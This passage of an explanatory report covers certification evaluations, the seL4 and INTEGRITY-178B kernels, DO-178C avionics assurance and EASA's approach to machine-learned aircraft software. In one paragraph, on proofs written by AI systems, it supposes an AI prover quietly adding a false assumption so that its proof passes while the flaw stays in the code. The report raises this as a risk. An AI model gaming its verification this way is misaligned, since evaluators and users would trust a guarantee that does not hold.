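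A similar error probably caused Minerva, a timing flaw in a certified smart card. The card used a separately certified library with two sets of elliptic-curve functions, one secure and one fast, and the card's programmers seem to have called the fast ones by mistake. In both cases evaluators had examined the component, but the error was in how another company used it, so a higher assurance level for the component wouldn't have helped.

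Evaluators missed ROCA and EUCLEAK because they did not understand the flawed code well enough. The code was in scope and available to them, and they considered the right attackers. *Breaking the Estonian ID* (Svenda, 2025), a talk by one of ROCA's discoverers, describes laboratories as strong on security testing but without the time to gain more than a moderate understanding of the product. They also have to avoid losing the vendor as a customer. Patel adds that vendors often buy in their cryptography, so the most exact claims in an evaluation concern the parts that the vendor understands least.

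The structure required from EAL5 upward makes code easier to follow, but neither flaw depended on tangled code. To find them, an evaluator had to know or suspect that a clearly written routine was mathematically weak. More time for specialists to experiment would probably have helped more than additional design documents.

Evaluators can also understand a product well but test it against the wrong threat. Windows 2000 was certified on the assumption that networks would be well behaved, and Janovsky and colleagues give a starker example, a network camera. Its certification report states that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. The evaluators therefore probably didn't test the network interface, where an intruder with a laptop would start. A higher assurance level would have required more evidence about the camera, but still on the assumption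 that its network had no attackers.

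## Operating-system kernels with formal proofs

Infineon's evaluators had access to the flawed routines and still passed them. A formal proof covers every case, including those no reader thinks of, so it could catch errors that careful reading misses. The most complete attempts at such proofs have been for kernels, the parts of operating systems that run with unrestricted access to the hardware. One mistake in a kernel can defeat the protections of every program on the machine.

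INTEGRITY-178B, a kernel from the American company Green Hills Software, passed a US evaluation in 2008 with a proof about a model of the kernel. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, finished a proof about the actual C source code of their own kernel, seL4.

### What a separation kernel does

INTEGRITY-178B is a *separation kernel*. It divides one computer into partitions that behave like separate machines, with only the connections that the system's designer allows. If the login server ran on a separation kernel, the web front end, which strangers can reach, would be in one partition, and the checker and the passwords would be in another. The designer would allow the front end only to send guesses and receive replies. An attacker who took over the front end could keep guessing, but the kernel would stop them from reading the passwords in the other partition's memory.

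According to NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the designer sets these rules in a fixed configuration file, which also gives each partition its memory, communication links and processor time. The kernel has no file system, command prompt or user logins, and in the evaluated version no device drivers ran with the kernel's privileges. Evaluators therefore had far less to examine than in Windows 2000.

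### The evidence for INTEGRITY-178B

SAIC, the laboratory that had evaluated Windows 2000, assessed Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178B kernel against a US government protection profile for separation kernels that need "High Robustness". The profile replaced many of the Common Criteria's components with its own, so SAIC concluded that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level", although it met the profile. Green Hills still announced an EAL6+ certificate, according to Control Global's *Green Hills Software's Integrity OS gets NIAP security certification* (2008). sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* also lists EAL6+, and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), for a later version, lists "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

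Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe the proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, though they had a rival kernel, seL4, to promote. The proof shows isolation between partitions in a detailed, hand-written model of the kernel, and a careful informal argument connects the model to the code. They think the model probably has enough detail to cover all the interesting behaviour. But a programming error could still break isolation in the kernel itself, and someone could change the code without updating the model.

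Green Hills relied on testing to catch such errors. Its automated tests recorded which code they reached, and the company used these records to ensure the tests exercised every instruction and both outcomes of every decision. SAIC ran the whole suite and read the tests' source code to check whether they covered what Green Hills claimed. It added few tests of its own, mostly for the tools that configure the kernel. The National Security Agency then attacked the kernel with its own tools and those the laboratories used, and judged that it resisted attackers with high attack potential.

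SAIC also had to devise much of its method, because the standard manuals gave no instructions for many of the profile's requirements. NIAP's overseers approved the new steps and convened a panel three times to review the security target, the design and the tests. The evaluation therefore depended heavily on the judgement of a few specialists.

The kernel can close most covert channels and slow the others to any chosen rate, with some loss of performance. But the manual only outlines how the settings affect leakage, and NIAP warned that customers who need a particular limit on leakage would have to analyse the channels further. Green Hills had written a report with most of the necessary information but didn't normally release it, and offered more detailed help under contract.

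Few kernels followed. In his lecture slides *Verification and seL4* (2023), Heiser, one of seL4's creators, quotes the National Security Agency's March 2010 conclusion that evaluating separation kernels on ordinary commercial hardware was infeasible because the hardware was too complex. The agency then withdrew its support for the profile and, by his account, stopped certifying at EAL5 and above.

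### From specification to C code in seL4

seL4 is a *microkernel*, which keeps as little as possible in the privileged part of the system and runs even device drivers as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each level follows the one above. They used Isabelle, a program in which people construct proofs and the machine checks every step.

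The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows how the levels differ. A *thread* is a running strand of a program, and the kernel's *idle thread* runs when nothing else needs to.

| Level | What the scheduler does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification | Searches queues from the highest priority down and takes the first ready thread | 13,000 lines of Isabelle |
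| C code | Does the same with pointers and linked lists | 8,700 lines of C |

The team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. They tested programs on it and used a tool to translate it into the executable specification. Then they rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed. Because the proof connects the C code to the two specifications and doesn't rely on the Haskell version, a translation mistake could not invalidate it.

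The link between levels is a *refinement*, meaning that the lower level never does anything the upper level forbids. Let s be a state of the lower level and σ a state of the upper one, and let R(σ, s) mean that the two match. The team had to prove that:

- if R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can move from s to s′,
- then the upper level can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

Suppose threads A and B are ready and A has the higher priority. The executable specification picks A. The abstract specification allows A, B or the idle thread, so it has a matching step. If a programming error made the kernel pick a thread that was still waiting for a message, no step in the specification above it would match and the proof would fail. A refinement of a refinement is also a refinement, so the two proofs together show that the C code follows the abstract specification.

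Most of the work went into *invariants*, which are facts that remain true whatever the kernel does. For instance, the priority queues repeat information already in each thread's record, so the team had to prove that the two never conflict in a way that matters. They proved more than 150 invariants. In the first refinement, invariants took 80 per cent of the effort.

As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop or follows a null pointer, and no program can subvert it with a buffer overflow or a malformed request. The team modelled user programs as able to do anything, so these results hold for malicious programs too.

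However, the team made the proof feasible partly by limiting when operations can overlap, which is what broke the login server's lockout. The verified kernel runs on one processor and checks for interruptions only at a few chosen points. Klein and colleagues considered proofs about concurrent programs much harder and left multiprocessor machines for later.

### What the proof found

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or updates made in one place and forgotten in another. In one case the hardware returned a special value to signal no interrupt, but the code tested for a different value. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

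The proof project provides better evidence for deep examination than certified products have, because the team counted defects in the same code before and after. The comparison is still biased towards the proof, since the earlier work was ordinary use of the kernel and no laboratory had tried to break it. The first refinement also led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to fix design errors.

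The Common Criteria (2012) assumed that examining all of a product's code would almost always be impractical and would most likely add no assurance beyond that of a well-targeted sample. The seL4 results count against the second claim, because a sample may well include the most delicate routine but still miss typing mistakes, which can be anywhere in the code.

### The binary and the remaining assumptions

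In 2009 the team still had to trust the compiler. They later proved automatically that the compiled program behaves as the C code does. They found no genuine compiler errors, only small mismatches between the compiler's interpretation of C and their own, none of which had led to wrong behaviour. No level of the Common Criteria requires such a proof.

The seL4 team still assumed that four things were correct:

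- **Hand-written assembly code.** About 600 lines save and restore a program's state and control the hardware directly.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines of C set up the kernel when the machine starts. The theorems apply only once it is running.
- **Cache management.** Processors keep copies of recently used data and address translations. If the kernel fails to clear an outdated copy, a program might still reach memory it no longer has any right to. The team tested this part.
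- **The hardware.** The processor has to behave as its documentation describes.

By 2014 the proofs applied to two generations of ARM processor, but the Intel version remained unverified. The project's own website, Trustworthy Systems, lists 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The original proof left out almost a fifth of the combined C and assembly source.

The team also proved that a program can change only the data it has authority over, and that the kernel can keep secrets from leaking between partitions if its users configure it properly. The second proof doesn't cover leaks through the processor's caches.

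### What the proof cost

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20.5, including 9 for tools and libraries that later projects can reuse. Klein and colleagues estimate that writing and verifying a new kernel would take them 8 person-years, twice their estimate for building a similar kernel by ordinary methods without a proof. Their later proofs about security, the compiled program, a faster message routine and system configuration bring the total to about 31 person-years.

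The kernel's estimated cost was $362 for each line of code, and a repeat would cost an estimated $127. These estimates have been compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for EAL6, which is a lower standard on paper. Heiser attributes that rule to Green Hills and says it covers design, implementation, evaluation and certification. The $362 covers designing, writing and proving the kernel, but not laboratory fees, a certification body or the other documents an evaluation needs. The figures do support the narrower claim that proving a small kernel's code need not cost more than the paperwork and examination for a high certificate.

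### More than EAL7, and less

EAL7, like the Orange Book's class A1, requires formal proof only down to the level of the design. The seL4 proofs extend from the abstract specification through the code to the compiled program, so they establish that the implementation matches the design, which an EAL7 evaluator would otherwise have to check by reading.

Several of EAL7's other requirements are outside what a proof can supply:

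- Evaluators repeat all the developer's tests, which can expose a wrong assumption about the hardware.
- They search for weaknesses as a highly capable attacker would, and such an attacker may use the assembly code, the boot process or the power supply.
- They examine the manuals, because a correct kernel with a misleading manual can end up with an unsafe configuration.
- They check that nobody can tamper with the product during development or delivery. A customer who receives an altered copy gets no benefit from a proof about the original.

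seL4 could even have difficulty with the rule that designs must be layered and simple from EAL6 upwards. Klein and colleagues explain that reducing a kernel to its essentials makes its parts depend heavily on one another, and their diagram of which routines call which is a dense tangle. An evaluator could reasonably fail that structure, even though the code has a stronger proof than the standard requires.

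### Can a checked proof replace understanding?

If a machine has checked every step of a kernel's proof, perhaps evaluators need to understand only the specification, the assumptions and the checker, and can ignore the code.

Several facts support this argument. Isabelle can export a proof for a separate, simple program to verify, so the checker can be small. The program checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on sampling or on a reader who may be tired. Anyone with the files can rerun the check, which would help governments that don't trust one another's laboratories. The seL4 team also reruns its proofs automatically after each change to the code, so the evidence doesn't fall out of date unnoticed, as INTEGRITY-178B's model could.

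Even with seL4's formal proof, an evaluator would still have 6,700 lines to read, compared with 9,300 for the whole source. These consist of 4,900 lines of abstract specification, 1,200 lines of boot code and 600 lines of assembly. The specification uses simpler ideas than the C code, such as sets and lists, and is a third as long when both are expressed in the same notation. But evaluators need to know Isabelle to read it, and most of them probably don't.

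The main objection is that the specification may be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that the proof doesn't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They reply that whole classes of error disappear, and that the remaining errors are easier to find in a shorter, more abstract text.

That reply works for incorrect statements in the specification but is weaker for omissions. Suppose the kernel ran thread A before thread B whenever a secret bit in another partition's memory was 1, and B before A whenever it was 0. The abstract specification allows any ready thread to run next, so each choice is legal and the refinement proof succeeds. But A and B can learn the bit from the order in which they run. An evaluator who checked every line of the abstract scheduler could easily find nothing wrong.

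The seL4 team knew that their first theorem did not prove that secrets stay within a partition. To prove this, they spent about one and a half person-years removing choices that the specification had left open, and they changed the scheduler. While working on the proof, they also found information channels that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The kernel had complied with its specification all along, and users had to configure the system to close the channels.

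This episode supports both sides. An attempted proof revealed channels that years of design knowledge had not. But somebody first had to ask whether information could leak, and the 2009 specification would not have prompted that question. EUCLEAK, the timing leak in Infineon's chips, is a more serious example of this limitation. A specification that describes only inputs and outputs omits timing, so a proof that the code computed correct signatures would have succeeded despite the leak.

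Judging the assumptions also takes expertise. For example, the proof treats certain assembly routines as having no effect on the memory that the C code uses, which is true only if the programmers call those routines correctly. To check this, an evaluator has to know both the processor and the C code around each call.

A checked proof can replace most of an evaluator's search for coding mistakes, the search that found 144 defects in seL4. The evaluator still has to understand the product's purpose, its attackers and its hardware well enough to notice what the model omits. Under the Common Criteria, a formal model serves partly to help an evaluator judge how well the developer has understood the security functions, but a proof that passes the checker doesn't by itself show that anyone has understood them.

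### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems have begun to write machine-checked proofs, which could reduce the effort that has kept formal work rare. The checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so an evaluator doesn't need to trust the AI system. These systems are well suited to finding invariants, because a proof that relies on a wrong guess fails the check.

The seL4 kernel and its correctness proof took 22.7 person-years, of which design, coding and the specifications accounted for just under three. If the tools already existed and machines wrote every proof for free, these figures suggest the cost would fall from $362 to roughly $45 a line. This is a lower limit, since people would still have to check the specification and run the proving system.

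Savings on maintenance may matter more. The team once added a feature that changed less than 5 per cent of the kernel's code, and redoing the affected proofs took about a person-year, 17 per cent of the original proof effort. Buyers complained for decades that evaluated products were out of date by the time they could order them. If a machine could repair the proofs overnight, the developer could ship the new version with its evidence.

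Less expensive proofs would remove only some of the obstacles. Honeywell dropped its formal work because it expected few extra customers, and the National Security Agency gave up on separation kernels because commercial hardware was too complex to evaluate. An AI system can't prove much about a processor whose maker hasn't described it accurately.

People would also learn less from the work if an AI system did the proving and reported only success. The seL4 team found design errors while trying to prove the kernel correct, and discussed changes with the programmers. In one case, knowing the invariants let them make an improvement in one line instead of 20. With an AI system doing the proofs, the developer would have a stronger guarantee but might understand the product less well.

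The greatest danger is letting the prover change what it has to prove. About half of the 500 changes made during seL4's first refinement were meant to make verification easier, and the people who made them knew the kernel. An AI system with the same freedom might get stuck on the login server's lockout and add an assumption that guesses arrive one at a time. The proof would then pass with the flaw still in the code. An evaluator would have to read every change to the specification and the assumptions, and know how the server works to recognise that this assumption is false.

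## Aircraft software, hand-written and machine-learned

Aviation regulators don't require proofs like seL4's, although a software fault in an airliner can kill hundreds of people. Manufacturers instead follow DO-178C, guidelines for airborne software that the American standards body RTCA wrote jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as the definitive way to show that airborne software complies with their rules. The guidelines assume that people write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. Companies now also want to fly neural networks, which get their behaviour from training data, and regulators are working out what evidence to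 ask for instead.

### Levels set by the worst failure

Engineers assign the level before they apply DO-178C, during a safety assessment of the whole system. The level depends on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft and the people aboard. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, lists the number of *objectives* at each level. An objective is a result that the developer must achieve and document, such as source code that agrees with the design.

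| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous, such as multiple injuries | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective needs *independence* if someone other than the item's author has to verify it. The verifier may work for the same company. Regulators, or engineers they have authorised, then audit the developer's evidence. Ansys, another tool supplier, counts 30 objectives that need independence at level A, so the last column is approximate.

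At level D, the developer mainly shows that the software meets its top-level requirements, much as an EAL1 evaluator tests a product from outside. From level C, reviewers also compare the design with the requirements and the source code with the design, which accounts for much of the increase from 26 objectives to 62. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but an independent person has to check 12 more objectives than at level B.

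A company buying a login server can pick whatever Evaluation Assurance Level it thinks is worth paying for. An aircraft manufacturer can lower its software's assurance level only by redesigning the system so that a software failure does less harm, for instance by adding a separate backup.

Regulators also limit how often a failure may occur according to its severity. The limit is once in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure, once in ten million for a hazardous one, and once in 100,000 for a major one. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how the catastrophic limit could be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes.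 To expect none of them in the fleet's lifetime, engineers have to make each one rarer than about once in a billion hours.

### Four tests for one decision

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its brakes. They could cause a crash if they rose at the wrong moment, so suppose that the software controlling them is at level A. One of its requirements is that, if the pilot has armed the spoilers, they rise when there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. A programmer would write this decision as:

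(weight or spinning) and armed

DO-178C requires developers to derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The measure becomes stricter with the level:

- *Statement coverage*, required from level C, means that the tests run every statement. One test in which the spoilers rise is enough here.
- *Decision coverage*, required from level B, means that every decision comes out both true and false. That takes two tests.
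- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), required at level A, means that the tests also show each condition changing the outcome by itself while the others stay the same.

Four tests achieve MC/DC for the spoilers:

| Test | Weight | Spinning | Armed | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

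Only the weight differs between tests 1 and 2, only the spinning between tests 2 and 3, and only the arming between tests 1 and 4. These four tests are half of the eight possible combinations of the three conditions. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but can need as few as 11 tests.

If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "weight or (spinning and armed)", the spoilers would rise whenever there was weight on the wheels, including during a take-off run. The faulty code would pass tests 1 and 2, which together achieve decision coverage, but fail test 4.

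However, developers measure coverage on the code they have, which may be wrong. A tester could replace test 4 with one in which the wheels are spinning, there is no weight on them and the spoilers are unarmed. These four tests also achieve MC/DC for the faulty line, which passes them all. The developer would then depend on a reviewer who compares the line with the requirement. Critics have also complained that MC/DC is extremely costly and that studies have not substantiated its benefits.

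At Level A, developers also have to verify any instructions the compiler adds that they can't trace to the source code. Developers who want to rely on a tool's results without checking them have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works as intended.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

It might seem simpler to ignore the code and fly the software in a simulator until everyone is satisfied. This works for modest requirements. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true probability of failure in each trial were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99 per cent confident that the true probability is below p, testers need that chance to be no more than 1 per cent:

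(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 ÷ p

To demonstrate a failure probability of one in a thousand, testers need 4,603 trials without a failure. A failure rate of one in a billion hours requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. Even with 100 copies running day and night, the test would take over 5,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 examined this problem and the apparent ways around it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows a test with more than ten.

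Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on less than 0.1 per cent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs take longer and longer to find because the common ones appear early and only rare ones remain.

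Running the tests faster than real time helps only with software that handles inputs infrequently. Software that makes one decision a day could reach the target in 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controls typically process ten or more inputs a second, so the same testing would take over a million years.

A third idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and their failures were unrelated, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so separate teams can make mistakes on the same ones. Engineers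 would have to measure how often the versions in a real aircraft fail together, which requires the same impossibly long test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test should lead a person to believe. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for T hours without failing, they calculated:

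chance of surviving another t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a test of realistic length must therefore have had most of that confidence before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for a source of such confidence and found little. For example, if a company's development method has succeeded in all of n projects, their formula puts the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short. Engineers can gain confidence in a bridge by building it stronger than it needs to be, but software has no obvious equivalent, because it usually fails on an unlucky combination of events and not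 under excessive load.

### A probability that the software has no faults

Littlewood and Rushby later offered an account of what the reviews, analyses and coverage measurements contribute. In their view, people who follow DO-178B, the previous edition of the guidelines, are gathering evidence that the software may be *perfect*. They use the word in a restricted sense. Perfect software may contain harmless mistakes, but it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Reviewers can't be certain of perfection, but they can give it a probability. The chance of a critical failure is then:

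P(failure) = P(not perfect) × P(failure, if not perfect)

Reading and analysis can lower the first factor, which testing can hardly reach, and testing can lower the second.

The benefit is clearest over a long period. Suppose reviewers justify a 90 per cent probability that the spoiler software is perfect, meaning that it has no critical fault. The chance that it ever causes a critical failure is then at most 10 per cent, whether it flies for a thousand hours or a hundred million. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a failure rate of one in a billion hours gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The modest-sounding claim of 90 per cent can therefore support the same lifetime figure as a failure rate that nobody could test. Strigini, Wright and colleagues, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, also give lifetime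 freedom from failure as a reason to make such claims.

The two claims differ, though, if the software turns out to be faulty. If a program that meets the billion-hour rate ever fails, it will probably fail only once in the life of the fleet, while an imperfect one might fail every week.

The idea also helps with systems that have a backup. Littlewood and Rushby developed it from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is perfect, and it was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. Engineers can't multiply the two systems' failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail, because a situation that causes one to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail too.

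The plant is in danger only if both the main system and the backup fail, and the backup can fail only if it has a fault. Whether it has one depends on its design, not on which emergency occurs. Evaluators can therefore multiply the main system's failure probability by the probability that the backup has a fault.

Suppose, cautiously, that the main system fails once in a thousand demands and that the backup has a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect. Both then fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Rushby add another one in 100,000 for causes that affect both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, for a total of about two in 100,000. Better software would improve this very little, because the allowance for shared causes would remain. The calculation also depends on the backup being simple enough for specialists to analyse completely, which is close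 to what the Anderson panel wanted from the reference monitor.

Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in estimating the probability that a program is perfect. They consider probabilities of imperfection between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand credible for a simple, formally verified program. Those figures are expert judgements, and checking them would require a great many similar programs.

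### The missing measurement and the service record

The main objection to DO-178C's levels is that nobody has measured how they relate to failure rates. No study shows that software meeting all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours, or how much more often level C software fails. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners formally excluded software faults, so manufacturers never had to show that their software met it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the guidelines' reason for giving no advice on predicting reliability from development data: existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

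Littlewood and Rushby defend the guidelines but concede much of this. They write that engineers usually know very little about how much a given practice improves software on average, and generally nothing about its effect on a particular system.

Littlewood and Rushby reply that experience has justified regulators in letting airlines depend on software developed to the highest assurance levels for functions where a failure could be catastrophic. For example, the flight controls of the Airbus fleets have accumulated an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure in the parts that use several different versions of the software. Littlewood and Rushby also cite an argument that, as failure-free hours mount up, people should increasingly attribute the record to perfect software rather than to a very low failure rate.

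This record is better evidence than any Common Criteria scheme has produced, because millions of flights would have exposed a common fault. But it shows that the practice works as a whole, without showing which part is responsible. Airliners also have experienced pilots and duplicate systems, and their manufacturers tend to change designs slowly. To learn what MC/DC contributes, somebody would have to compare similar software tested with and without it. The record is also weaker for new kinds of function, since most of the flight hours come from functions engineers have understood for decades.

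Littlewood and Rushby also describe failures that the objectives were unlikely to prevent. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London began to lose engine power over Europe because the tanks feeding two engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in command, but a fault in it kept its correct commands from reaching the pumps. Another computer detected the low fuel level, but the warning system was designed to ignore that computer unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

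In 2008 another Airbus, an A330, had an accident near Learmonth in Australia because its algorithm for discarding false sensor readings was poor. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that critical aircraft software generally meets its detailed requirements, and that the remaining faults are often in the requirements. In the Common Criteria's terms, the aviation process is good at establishing correctness but less good at establishing sufficiency. More code coverage wouldn't have helped the A340, but an engineer who understood the whole fuel system might have questioned the rule for ignoring the warning.

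### When behaviour comes from data

An inspector can trace the spoiler requirement to a line of design, then a line of code, and finally the tests that exercise it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (2026) describes this traceability as part of the foundation of aviation software certification.

Suppose a company replaces the line of code with a neural network and trains it on recordings of thousands of landings. The network takes the same three inputs and uses numerical *weights* to calculate whether to raise the spoilers. Training adjusted these weights until the network's answers matched the recordings. If the pilots had armed the spoilers in every recorded landing, the network may have learned to ignore whether they are armed. An inspector can't look for the missing "and armed", because no single weight corresponds to any of the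 conditions. The network would also pass tests on further recordings if the pilots had armed the spoilers in all of those too.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain that coverage measurements also lose their value. Every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. The program that runs the network is typically a short series of multiplications and additions with few decisions. Developers could write it to level A standards, and it would correctly execute whatever weights it was given.

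Littlewood and Rushby's argument is also hard to apply to a learned function. Reviewers can't claim that a network that recognises aircraft in camera images is probably perfect, because they know it sometimes misses one. They have to measure its failure rate by testing instead, and testing can't support the most demanding claims.

A simple monitor might make up for some of this. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft systems in which a small, possibly perfect program watches a complex one and raises an alarm when it does something unsafe. For a network that recommends a cruising altitude, the monitor would only have to reject altitudes outside the aircraft's limits. But a monitor for the camera system would have to detect the aircraft in the picture, which is the task the network was meant to perform.

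### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's response is *learning assurance*. Its aim is to establish, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, EASA's guidance keeps the usual process for the system as a whole and adds a parallel one for the data and the model. For a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, the work would go roughly as follows:

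1. Engineers write requirements for the *machine-learning constituent*, which is the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. They also define the conditions in which it will operate. They might require it to detect a light aircraft three kilometres away, in daylight and outside cloud.
2. They collect images and check that the set is complete, accurate and correctly labelled. If the system will fly over mountains in winter, they need images of aircraft against snow. They divide the data into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
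3. They choose measures of performance and train the model on the ground. They record the data, the settings and the software, so that an auditor can trace how they produced a particular version.
4. They test the model on images that played no part in its training. They also calculate a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model might do in service than it did in the tests, and check that small changes to an image don't upset it.
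5. They convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer and show that it still performs as well. Training usually takes place on powerful machines with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft.
6. They install the model in the complete system and verify it against the original requirements. If they later change the computer or its software, they have to work out which of these steps to repeat.

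An auditor can check the data and results at every step without learning why the network recognises an aircraft. If the model finds the aircraft in all of 46,000 independent test images, the developer can be 99 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. But successive frames from one flight are nearly identical, so 46,000 images might amount to only a few hundred independent ones. The 99 per cent confidence also holds only if the test images resemble those the model will receive in service.

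EASA gives machine-learning applications an AI level based on how much they leave to people, in addition to the level based on severity. Levels 1A and 1B cover assistance to a human, 2A and 2B cover teamwork between a human and the system, and 3A and 3B cover advanced automation. A camera system that only displays nearby traffic would be at AI level 1, but a missed aircraft could still be dangerous if pilots had stopped looking out of the window.

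Both classifications affect which learning assurance objectives a developer must meet, and more critical applications need independent checks on more of them. For now, EASA accepts machine learning only in components below levels A and B, the two most severe, and only if developers train the model in advance on labelled examples. Developers also can't justify a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system.

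EASA's approach is a cautious way to match understanding to stakes. Developers of hand-written software can meet a higher assurance level by reading the code more closely and applying stricter test coverage. No agreed method yet justifies level A for a neural network, so EASA limits the harm the network can do.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA also asks for *explainability*, by which it means the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. Engineers and auditors need enough detail to find faults and justify the model's behaviour. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations short enough to use while they work, especially at AI levels 1 and 2, where a person is expected to act on the output or overrule it.

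Developers might meet the demand by choosing a simpler kind of model or by extracting approximate rules from a network. They might also produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. A heatmap could show that the camera system responded to the horizon rather than the aircraft. But a heatmap centred on the aircraft doesn't show that the network would find the next aircraft. Interpretability research aims to explain more fully what a network's internal parts compute.

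EASA accepts that full insight into a model may not be achievable, and expects additional safety measures in that case. The guidance doesn't require an auditor to understand a network as well as a level A reviewer understands source code. Developers must also arrange to record data in service, so that they can monitor safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

### A neural network for cruising altitudes

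The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early application from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The function recommends the best cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because its failure would have only minor effects, which put it at level D.

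The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in a document for that project. Like EASA, the FAA refused to accept that the assurance requirements could be relaxed just because the network was only one component.

This case was favourable both because the stakes were low and because the network imitates an existing algorithm, which engineers can in principle run to get the right answer for any input. The camera system has no such reference, so people have to label each image. Success at level D with a network of this kind is therefore little evidence that the approach would work for learned vision at a higher level.

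The FAA has also questioned whether the emerging standards focus too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the network and show that the installed system meets them. These characteristics include how closely the network's output matches the expected answer, how much a small change in input changes the output, and whether the data covers the full range of valid inputs. Checking the data's coverage would expose the spoiler network's problem, since its recordings contain no landing with the spoilers unarmed.

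The disagreement matters because evidence about process is indirect. Reviewers of hand-written code can examine the process and also read the code line by line. For a network, good training records can make a serious mistake less likely, but somebody still has to find out what the network does.

### Rules and standards in 2026

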